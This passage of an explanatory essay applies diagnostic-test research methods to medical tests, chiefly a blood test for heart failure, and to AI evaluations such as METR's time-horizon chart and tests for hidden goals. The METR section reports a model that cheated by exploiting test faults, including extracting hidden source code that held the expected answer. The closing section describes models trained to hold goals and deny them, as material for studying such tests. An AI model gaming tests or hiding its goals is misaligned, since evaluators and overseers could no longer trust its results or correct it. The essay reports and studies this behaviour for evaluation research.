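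Wagner and Krieger asked why anyone would use doctors' inaccurate estimates when researchers can calculate a likelihood ratio directly from sensitivity and specificity. This is a fair point about judging the test alone, but judging how doctors use it requires both columns of the table. A study with only the middle column could not distinguish the doctors' sound use of urine cultures from their overreaction to stress tests.

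### Can doctors report their own beliefs?

Gordon Guyatt's objections to doctors' reports about treatment are also relevant to the probabilities doctors estimate, which are also inconsistent. According to course material from the University of California, San Francisco, doctors' estimates vary widely, and doctors do not properly use the likelihood ratio to revise a starting probability, even when they know it. Part of a measured change in belief may therefore be noise.

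If researchers ask for the first probability only after the result has come, hindsight can distort it. A doctor who thought a stone 30% likely before the test and 80% likely after it might remember the first estimate as 50%. The score would then be 0.60 instead of 0.97, understating how much the test changed the doctor's estimate. Doctors can also err in the other direction. Wagner and Krieger worried that doctors who had committed themselves to ordering a test would give biased estimates after it, and thought researchers would need contrived cases to prevent this. Researchers can use written scenarios for this purpose, but doctors may answer differently about a patient on paper than about one in their care.

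Researchers cannot observe a doctor's belief directly to check it against the probability the doctor reports, but they can also ask for a decision. The UCSF material suggests that doctors may be less inconsistent when they answer with a decision.

Lijmer and colleagues add a more basic objection. A study of this kind examines doctors' behaviour, so a finding of no change may reveal little about the test or its potential to improve health. They still consider such studies useful, because patients' outcomes usually depend on what doctors do with a result. If a test fails to help patients, a study of this kind may show whether the cause is a habit that doctors could change.

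The negative mammogram in the table is an example of this. The median practitioner's estimate did not change, although according to the evidence the odds of cancer should fall by a factor of between 4 and 20. The result therefore carries information that doctors are not using, but a researcher who looked only at belief change would conclude that it has no value. The remedy is to teach doctors how to read the result, since a more accurate machine would not help doctors who ignore its findings.

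### Better designs

If doctors record their first estimate before they see the result, hindsight can't distort it. In *Utilization of diagnostic radiologic examinations in the emergency department*, Eliastam, Rose and colleagues at Stanford had doctors record the likelihood of a fracture in injured patients who needed an X-ray, then compared these estimates with the radiologist's final reading in 24 regions of the body. The comparison shows how well the doctors predicted the reading. It is weaker evidence of whether they were right about the fracture, because the reading is the result of the test itself and can be wrong.

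Researchers therefore need to establish the correct diagnoses independently. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976) argue in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* that nobody can determine the quality of diagnostic decisions without knowing the correct answers, even though finding them may take long and careful follow-up of patients. They also describe how readers can rate their confidence in several categories, so that a single series of images gives several points on an ROC curve. Researchers could treat doctors' probability estimates as such ratings and draw one curve for the estimates made before the test and another for those made after it.

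A higher ROC curve after the test would mean that doctors had become better at separating the ill from the healthy. But the curve depends only on how doctors rank their patients by probability of illness. A doctor who estimates 60% and 90% when the correct probabilities are 10% and 40% can have a good ROC curve and still treat far too many people. The Brier score would detect this error, so the two measures work best together.

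Even when a doctor's beliefs truly improve, the test may not be the cause. A before-and-after study of beliefs attributes the whole change to the test, as the CT studies of treatment plans do. Wagner and Krieger point out that more information emerges as the illness develops. Without the urogram, the doctor might have learned some of the same things a week later. In that case, the benefit of the urogram is whatever the patient gains from earlier treatment.

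People sometimes change their answer just because they look twice, and a comparison group that looks twice without help would show how often this happens. A summary from NEJM, the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a company-funded experiment with software that detects wrist fractures. Researchers asked 40 emergency clinicians whether an X-ray showed a fracture, and then gave the software's help to a randomly chosen group. The researchers had trained the software on X-rays in which senior orthopaedic surgeons had marked fractures. If they also used surgeons' markings to judge the clinicians' answers, a fracture too faint for the surgeons to see would have counted as absent.

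When doctors would always order some test, the natural comparison is between tests. In a doctoral thesis at McGill University, Boyle (1983) randomly assigned 231 hospital patients with suspected liver masses or disorders of the pancreas to CT, ultrasound or a nuclear medicine scan, and assessed how each affected diagnosis and management. Random assignment makes the groups similar apart from chance differences, so a difference in how much doctors' beliefs change is more likely to come from the scans.

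A Level 3 study of any test must therefore record each person's probability for a precisely defined outcome before and after they see the test result. This includes studies of forecasters who revise their predictions after an AI evaluation. The study must also record the result itself, anything else each person learned between the two estimates, and the estimates of comparable people who did not see the result. It also needs the true outcome, from a source independent of the test, and the probability at which each person would act differently. The true outcome may take years to emerge, but researchers must record the first estimates before anyone sees the result, because they cannot reliably recover them later.

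## METR's time horizon and the forecasts it moved

METR, a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do. It is best known for a chart of models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors who study the chart for signs that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Of all AI evaluations, this one seems the most likely to work at Level 3, by changing what people believe.

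*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then seemed to quicken. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later.

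### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer program can grade. It pays skilled people with an average of about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

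The AI model then attempts each task six times, with tools that let it write and run code. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve is easiest to read in odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^s

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even. Suppose h is 2 hours and s is 1. The odds are then 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task, a probability of 80%, and 1 to 4 on an 8-hour task, or 20%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

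The horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, although people often take it for the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports, for example, that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

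### How precise the number is

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. If a model solves many of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where the model's limit lies. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

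The statistical method also affects time horizons. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon.

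METR's formula also assumes that making a task ten times longer always reduces the odds of success by the same factor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows them as equal steps.

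The time horizon was most uncertain for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. METR (2026) reported in June that the model did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set of tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
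|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, and at that pace a 24-fold increase takes a year and a half. Scoring the cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly, whereas scoring it as success assumes that Sol would have solved all of them without cheating. METR considered none of the three values robust.

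*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, followed in November with a newer set of tasks. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should raise the ceiling on what METR can measure, but human times for them are the most expensive to collect, and Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates.

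### What to check the horizon against

At Level 2, researchers need a reference standard for whether a model can do the work its horizon implies. The obvious candidate is real work, judged by the people who need it done. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways, acknowledged by METR, in which METR's tasks are tidier than real work: a program can grade every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or limit the model's resources. METR found that models did worse on its messier tasks.

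*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of the project's conventions. If passing the tests counts as a positive result and a maintainer's approval is the reference standard, half of the positive results were false positives.

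SWE-bench is not part of METR's task set, but METR also grades answers automatically, and it says that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. If maintainers rejected half of the passing answers at every task length, the model would succeed less than half the time even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 50% horizon. Rejections are presumably rarer for short tasks, so the real effect on the horizon would be smaller. To interpret the rejection rate, one would also need to know how often maintainers reject human programmers' code under the same conditions.

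METR has also run a randomised trial of experienced developers. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI models from early 2025 slowed them down by 19%. This result can be consistent with METR's time horizons, which had reached about 40 minutes in January 2025. The people METR times on its tasks are new to each project, whereas a developer who knows the code may need far less time and gain less from AI help. The trial provides little evidence about current models, whose measured horizons are many times longer.

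OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives newer models' success rates on tasks that the company's researchers handed to coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code. The last two columns of the table apply METR's formula to those rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hour tasks | Success, 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
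|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as METR's. The implied 80% horizon barely changed, because in October success fell less steeply as tasks got longer. On METR's tasks, the two horizons have followed similar trends. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data, so this is only a rough indication that reliability on real work has improved more slowly than the headline 50% horizon.

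Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from company data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests, and at 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figures he compares them with are 33 and 41 times longer. But he projected those figures from a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the projection. Another part may come from whose working time is measured, because an estimate he cites suggests that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. If the difference were tenfold, the benchmark figures would still be three or four times longer.

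OpenAI's figures are an imperfect reference standard too. Its researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026) found that they were delegating longer and higher-level work over time. If they hand over harder problems as the agents improve, the success rate at a given task length will understate the improvement. Selection also distorted the early heart scan studies, but there it made the test look better. In the September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out uncertain cases. Over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

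Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. In the November figures, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. METR's own November update supports this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on tasks with clear answers is therefore poor evidence about work that calls for judgement.

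METR has tried a measure that has no pass mark. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which spending on an AI model and spending on a human produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where METR put the human cost at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, though many were not very original. This test is closer to a reference standard because the work is real and the maintainer, who needs it, judged the results, but it covers only one project.

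### Forecasts before and after a result

On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. In March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ten more months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months would turn 12 hours into 32, which is above her median.

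The width of METR's published interval limits how far the result should have moved anyone. Someone might have thought the model's true horizon was equally likely to be 6 hours, about the level of the previous leader, or 12 hours. If the error in METR's estimate follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a spread that matches the published interval, an estimate of 12 hours is only 1.8 times as likely when the true horizon is 12 hours as when it is 6. That person's probability for 12 hours should then rise from 50% to 64%, which scores 0.25 on the log-likelihood measure from the urogram study. Cotra said she did not take the specific number literally.

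Her forecast also predicted what METR would measure later, much as the Stanford doctors predicted what the radiologist would report rather than whether the bone was broken. Forecasts of something that matters in itself, such as when AI will automate most programming, would better test whether the time horizon makes people's beliefs more accurate.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts such events. It has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted by Witkin). When it revised its forecasts in April 2026, it cited METR's data but also changed its own criterion. Similarly, a doctor who redefines the disease between two estimates will report a different probability even if the scan added no information. Readers therefore can't tell from the change in the project's dates how much METR's data changed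 its beliefs, unless the project also publishes the dates the old criterion would have given.

Public reactions are even harder to interpret. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the chart with a 50% horizon of around 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, describes widespread alarm on social media and objects that succeeding half the time is little evidence of reliability. Naam reads the model's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. The alarm suggests that some people changed their minds, but none had recorded a probability beforehand, and many had presumably read other news about the model in the same weeks.

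A larger shift in November had a different cause, a METR report on Anthropic. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the report changed the minds of some experts who had expected such acceleration later. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) The blogger thezvi agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report changed many people's views, but he made only minor changes to his own because he had already made major ones.

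A main piece of evidence in that report was Anthropic's test scores for its successive models, including three that the public had not seen. The time horizon chart therefore does not explain the difference between the October and December forecasts, even though METR produced both the chart and the report. Outsiders cannot fully check whether the new beliefs are better founded, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

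### Has a horizon changed a decision?

The horizon would reach Level 4 if it changed a decision about a model's release, its safeguards or public policy. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to such a decision. METR concluded that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the more serious level in OpenAI's safety framework. But it had set aside all three of its horizon values as unreliable, and relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's conclusion was also an outside opinion, and the decision remained OpenAI's.

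Anthropic's corresponding threshold is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. A time horizon could at most be indirect evidence that the company has reached it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cited the growth of the horizon in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, which presents an update to the International AI Safety Report, a report meant to inform policymakers. The update is advice, and a minister who read it might have made the same decisions without it.

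The Indian Express makes the boldest claim, that AI companies compete for higher scores and that investors have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping the curve will continue. It doesn't name any investment that would have been made differently without the chart. If the chart did attract money to larger models, it would have changed decisions, but not in a way that protects people from harm.

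None of these cases shows that a time horizon changed a decision. Timing may be part of the reason. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model and publishes the horizon only once the model is public, so a regulator who relies on the chart sees the number only after release. In May 2026 the chart still had no values for three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A developer that receives METR's results earlier could show any effect by writing down its release plan before they arrive and later publishing it alongside the final plan.

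## A blood test for heart failure and the four phases of diagnostic research

Fryback and Thornbury gave diagnostic accuracy a single level, but two studies of the same test's accuracy can reach very different figures. Sackett and Haynes (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, divided research on a test into four phases, each with its own question and choice of patients. Their example is a blood test for B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone the heart muscle releases under strain.

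A high level of BNP can be a sign of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. Doctors use echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to find out whether the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, is weak. Supporters of the blood test hoped it would reduce the number of patients who need the scan. Laboratories can measure either BNP or NT-proBNP, a fragment that heart cells release along with it. The two tests are about equally accurate but have different cut-offs.

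### From known patients to suspected ones

In Phase I, researchers ask whether test results differ between people known to have the disorder and people known to be healthy. *Influence of hypertension, left ventricular hypertrophy, and left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Talwar, Siebenhofer and colleagues, 2000) reports NT-proBNP levels in 15 people with normal hearts and in four groups with various combinations of high blood pressure, thickened heart muscle and a weak left ventricle. Sackett and Haynes report that the healthy people and the patients had very different median levels and ranges that did not overlap. The researchers concluded that the test was "a useful diagnostic aid for left ventricular dysfunction".

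That conclusion went too far, because doctors don't need a test to separate people whose diagnosis they already know. Fifteen healthy people are also too few to show that false positives are rare. Even if all 15 test negative, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. A Phase I study is cheap and quick, and is mainly useful for stopping work on a test that fails even this easy comparison.

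In Phase II, researchers start from the test result instead and ask whether people with a high level are more likely to have the disorder than people with a low one. They can often reuse the Phase I data. A Belgian team measured BNP in healthy people and in three groups of patients with coronary artery disease, whose left ventricles were weak to varying degrees. The Phase II analysis used the cut-off that best separated the patients with severe weakness from the healthy people. Sackett and Haynes call the results "extremely encouraging", but ask whether they are too encouraging, since the comparison leaves out everyone between the two extremes.

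The probability of illness after a positive result also depends on how many ill and healthy people the researchers recruit. Only half of the positive results were correct in the invented example of 1,000 patients, but 90% would be correct if the same test were used in a study with equal numbers of ill and healthy people.

Healthy volunteers may differ from patients in other ways. Taylor, Verbakel and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of point-of-care natriuretic peptide testing for chronic heart failure*, list a German study in which the heart patients were 63 years old on average and the healthy comparison group, made up of hospital employees, was 40, so age alone would probably have separated the groups quite well.

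Phase III deals with the patients for whom doctors would order the test in practice. In *Measuring brain natriuretic peptide in suspected left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, Landray, Lehman and Arnold (2000) studied 126 patients whom general practitioners had referred with suspected heart failure. All of them had the BNP blood test and an echocardiogram, which showed a weak ventricle in about a third. At a cut-off of 17.9 picograms per millilitre, the test had a sensitivity of 88% but a specificity of only 34%.

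Among 100 such patients, 33 of whom have a weak ventricle, the test would find 29 and miss 4. It would also give a positive result for 44 of the 67 others. A positive result raises the probability of a weak ventricle from 33% to only 40%, and a negative one lowers it to 15%. If doctors scanned only the patients who tested positive, they would avoid 27 scans but would miss 4 cases. Landray and colleagues concluded that routine measurement would be unlikely to improve diagnosis in the community.

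A different cut-off would not have made the test accurate, because levels in patients with and without a weak ventricle overlapped. The middle half of the patients with a weak ventricle had levels between 35.9 and 151.0 pg/ml, and the middle half of the others had levels between 12.2 and 54.3. A cut-off of 35.9 would miss a quarter of the patients with a weak ventricle and still flag between a quarter and a half of the others.

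The fall in specificity is expected, because the people without the disorder were now patients whose symptoms had worried a doctor, instead of healthy volunteers. Some presumably had other conditions that strain the heart and raise BNP. Sensitivity can fall for a similar reason, because suspected patients include mild cases that a study of severe ones leaves out. If a test detects 98% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 98% in a study of severe cases but about 70% in a clinic where three in four cases are mild.

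Phase III studies can have conflicting results, too. *Value of natriuretic peptides in assessment of patients*, published in 1997, also covered patients whose general practitioners suspected heart failure, but found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 84%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was therefore about 6, compared with 1.3 in the later study.

One possible reason is that the studies defined the disorder differently. The 1997 study looked for heart failure, while Landray and colleagues looked for a ventricle that contracts weakly, which is only one cause of it. A patient with another form of heart failure and a high BNP level would count as a true positive in the first study and a false positive in the second. The choice of cut-off may have mattered too. The 1997 study reports exactly the same sensitivity for a related hormone, which suggests its researchers chose each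 cut-off to reach that figure in their own data. Landray and colleagues took their cut-off from an earlier study. The definition probably explains more of the difference, since other cut-offs did not help in the later study.

### How to protect an accuracy study from bias

Sackett and Haynes want every patient in a Phase III study to have both the test and the reference standard, whatever the test shows, which they call an independent comparison. Suppose doctors in the example above scan all 73 patients with a positive result but only 9 of the 27 with a negative one, and the researchers leave out everyone who had no scan. On average, the scans would reveal 1.3 of the 4 missed cases. Measured sensitivity would rise from 88% to 96% and measured specificity would fall from 34% to 15%, even though the blood test had not changed. Ponieman and McGinn reviewed BNP studies from emergency departments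 and found that many may have had this bias or a bias in how they selected patients.

The comparison should also be blind, so that whoever interprets the scan does not know the blood result, and vice versa. A cardiologist who knows that BNP is high may be more likely to call a borderline heart weak, which makes the blood test look more accurate than it is.

Even a blind reference standard can be wrong. First10EM, an emergency physician's blog, describes Breathing Not Properly, a study of 1,586 breathless patients. Two cardiologists, who did not know the BNP results, reviewed each patient's records 30 days later and decided whether heart failure had caused the breathlessness. They disagreed on 11% of the patients overall and on 24% at one hospital. If the two made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 6% of the time, and even a perfect blood test would seem to make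 errors when compared with their diagnoses.

Researchers should enrol consecutive patients (everyone who meets the criteria, in order of arrival) so that they cannot skip difficult cases. They should also count missing and unclear results. In emergency departments, doctors often treat a BNP level below 100 pg/ml as evidence against heart failure and one above 500 as evidence for it, which leaves a wide range of unclear results in between. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have clear results, and 55 of these are correct. If researchers left out the unclear results, they would report 92% accuracy, even though only 55 of the 100 patients received a correct answer.

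Choosing the cut-off after seeing the data can also inflate a test's apparent accuracy, because researchers will pick the one that makes the test look best, and some of that advantage comes from chance. In a study of 599 breathless patients, the best cut-off for NT-proBNP was 900 pg/ml, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. According to First10EM, such figures will probably be lower when other researchers apply cut-offs chosen this way to new patients. Sackett and Haynes therefore say that nobody knows a promising test's true accuracy until at least one independent study has evaluated it.

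Repeating a study elsewhere can reveal a larger problem. Sackett and Haynes give unpublished figures on over 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis, whom doctors had examined for tenderness in the lower right abdomen.

| | Primary care | Hospital surgical wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with appendicitis | 14% | 63% |
| Patients with the tenderness | 21% | 82% |
| Specificity of the tenderness | 89% | 16% |
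| Likelihood ratio if present | 8 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio if absent | 0.2 | 1 |

The figures imply a sensitivity of a little over 80% in both places. Specificity was much lower in hospital because general practitioners tended to refer patients with the tenderness and keep the others. Most of the healthy people on the wards had therefore been sent there because they had the sign, so it could no longer distinguish them from the ill. Sackett and Haynes add that specificity does not always fall between primary care and hospital, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction and have to test the sign again in each setting.

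### Do tested patients fare better?

Phase IV studies examine whether patients who have the test end up healthier than similar patients who do not. Sackett and Haynes had no BNP study to illustrate this phase when they wrote their article. Two years later, *Use of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide in the Evaluation and Management of Acute Dyspnea* (Mueller, Scholer and colleagues, 2004) reported a randomised trial from Basel, Switzerland. The trial assigned 452 patients who came to an emergency department with breathlessness to the usual assessment with or without a rapid BNP test.

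The median time to discharge was 8 days for patients who had the test and 11 days for the others. Treatment cost an average of $5,410 for the tested patients and $7,264 for the others, and 15% of the tested patients went to intensive care, compared with 24% of the others. Within 30 days, 10% of the tested patients and 12% of the others had died. The trial was too small to determine whether that difference is real, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 fewer deaths per 100 patients to about 4 more.

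The doctors in the trial knew the BNP result. The American College of Cardiology's *Brain natriuretic peptide for Acute Shortness of breath Evaluation* (2010) lists this lack of blinding among the trial's limitations, though the design made it unavoidable. Doctors rely partly on judgement to decide when to send a patient home, and they may feel safer doing so when they have a laboratory result, whether or not the result is right.

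The final diagnoses are a further reason for caution. First10EM points out that 23% of the tested patients, but only 11% of the others, received a final diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that also causes breathlessness. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between randomly assigned groups. The BNP result may therefore have influenced the final diagnosis. Tested patients received appropriate treatment after about 60 minutes instead of 90, but the final diagnosis determined which treatment counted as appropriate.

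Later trials gave mixed results. In the table, the control group consists of patients whose doctors did not have the result.

| Trial | Patients | Main differences (tested vs control) | Deaths (tested vs control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2004 | 452 | Stay of 8 vs 11 days; cost of $5,410 vs $7,264 | 10% vs 12% |
| Canada, 2007 | 500 | 5.6 vs 6.3 hours in the emergency department; cost of $5,180 vs $6,129 | 4.5% vs 2.4% |
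| Netherlands, 2008 | 477 | Stay of 1.9 vs 3.9 days | No significant difference |
| Australia, 2009 | 612 | None significant | No significant difference |

The Canadian researchers measured NT-proBNP in every patient but showed it to only half of the doctors. The two groups of patients therefore differed only in whether their doctors knew the result, so the trial could isolate the effect of that knowledge, as a diagnostic trial needs to. More patients died in the group whose doctors saw the result, but this difference too could easily be chance. If the two Canadian groups were about equal in size, the Swiss and Canadian trials together had about 34 deaths among patients whose doctors had the result and 33 among the others.

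First10EM, which reviewed all the emergency department trials it could find, reports that none changed deaths, readmissions or treatment in the emergency department. Two reduced both time in hospital and total cost, and four did not. The setting may explain some of this variation. A Swiss hospital that kept its patients for 11 days had more room to shorten stays than one that sent them home after four. In the Australian trial, according to NEJM Clinician, senior emergency physicians directed care, while in the Dutch trial doctors still in specialist training usually saw the patients first. A test probably adds less to an experienced doctor's judgement than to a trainee's.

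The doctors' own accuracy helps explain why the test had so little effect on health. In Breathing Not Properly, the area under the ROC curve was 0.88 for the emergency physicians' judgement, 0.90 for BNP alone and an estimated 0.93 for the two combined. When the physicians were almost certain that a patient did or did not have heart failure, they were right more than 90% of the time. The test could mainly help with the patients they were unsure about, but it was less accurate for those patients.

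### A test for ruling heart failure out

Reviews and guidelines have settled on a narrower use for the test. A 2015 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues, which First10EM summarises, combined 37 studies of patients in acute care. At a cut-off of 300 pg/ml, NT-proBNP had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 43%. If a patient has a 47% probability of heart failure, the share in Breathing Not Properly, a negative result lowers it to about 2% but a positive result raises it to only 61%, so the test is much better at ruling out heart failure than at confirming it.

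Taylor and colleagues describe the limits that guidelines set for the blood test. The European Society of Cardiology's 2016 guidelines allow doctors to exclude heart failure in patients who are not acutely ill if BNP is below 35 pg/ml or NT-proBNP is below 125. In acute cases the limits are 100 and 300. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) set higher limits for general practitioners, who were to refer patients with suspected heart failure if BNP reached 100 or NT-proBNP reached 400. With a higher limit, fewer people without heart failure are sent for a scan, but more people who have it are missed.

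There is little evidence from general practice, where only five of the 37 studies that Taylor and colleagues analysed took place. Those that measured NT-proBNP found a sensitivity of 99% at 135 pg/ml, but the confidence interval ran from 57% to 100%, so the test might miss almost no patients with heart failure or about two in five. The results from Landray and colleagues are even less reassuring. Almost a quarter of their patients with a weak ventricle had BNP levels below the European limit of 35, and more than half had levels below the NICE limit of 100. This comparison is rough, because laboratory methods may have changed since 2000 and some of these patients may have had a weak ventricle without heart failure. The emergency department trials cannot show how well the test works in general practice, because their patients were much sicker. Taylor and colleagues called for large trials in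 primary care.

### Phases and levels compared

Sackett and Haynes's first three phases all fall within Fryback and Thornbury's Level 2, and Phase IV goes straight to Level 5.

| Phase | Question | Result for BNP | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Do results differ between known patients and healthy people? | No overlap | 2 |
| II | Are people with certain results more likely to have the disorder? | Severe cases and healthy people well separated | 2 |
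| III | Does the test work among patients whom doctors suspect of having it? | Sensitivity 88%, specificity 34% (Landray and colleagues) | 2 |
| IV | Do tested patients end up healthier? | Shorter stays in some trials, no detected effect on deaths | 5 |

The four phases are more useful than the six levels for judging a claim about accuracy. The Belgian study and the study by Landray and colleagues are both Level 2 evidence, but a general practitioner can learn what to expect from the test only from the second. The distinction between known and suspected cases also matters for tests of hidden goals in AI models, because researchers can try out these tests on known cases, using models they have trained to have such goals.

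The levels are more useful than the phases for explaining a disappointing trial. If researchers measured only deaths, they could not tell whether the test had failed because doctors already knew the diagnosis (Level 3), did not change the treatment (Level 4) or changed it to one that was no better. The BNP trials also recorded admissions, lengths of stay and costs, so they show that doctors in some hospitals did act differently. The phases also leave out the technical quality of the measurement (Level 1) and its cost to society (Level 6).

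Sackett and Haynes do not demand a Phase IV trial of every test. Sometimes the benefit is obvious, as when correctly diagnosing a deadly illness leads to life-saving treatment. A Phase III study can also hint at the outcome if its reference standard includes following untreated patients to see whether they stay well. But when a test looks for early disease in people without symptoms, Sackett and Haynes hold that researchers usually have to randomly assign people to have the test or not, and follow both groups, to learn whether it helps.

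## Tests for hidden goals in AI models

A hidden goal is one that an AI model's developers did not intend and that the model does not disclose when asked. Asking the model directly reveals little, because a model without the goal would also deny having it. Researchers instead look for indirect signs in the model's responses to many varied prompts or in its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

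To check such tests, researchers need models whose status they already know. They usually make them by training an existing model to have a particular goal or habit and to deny it. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. The known alteration then serves as the reference standard. Sackett and Haynes's four phases apply to these tests as follows.

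| Phase | Question about a test for hidden goals | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Do results differ between altered and normal models? | Altered models and normal ones |
| II | Are models with a positive result more likely to be altered ones? | A mix of altered and normal models |
| III | Does the test pick out hidden goals among new models? | Ordinary frontier models of unknown status |
| IV | Do fewer people come to harm when developers have the result? | Comparable models, with and without the result |

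Altered models can answer the questions of Phases I and II, and nearly all the published evidence belongs there.

### Searching altered models

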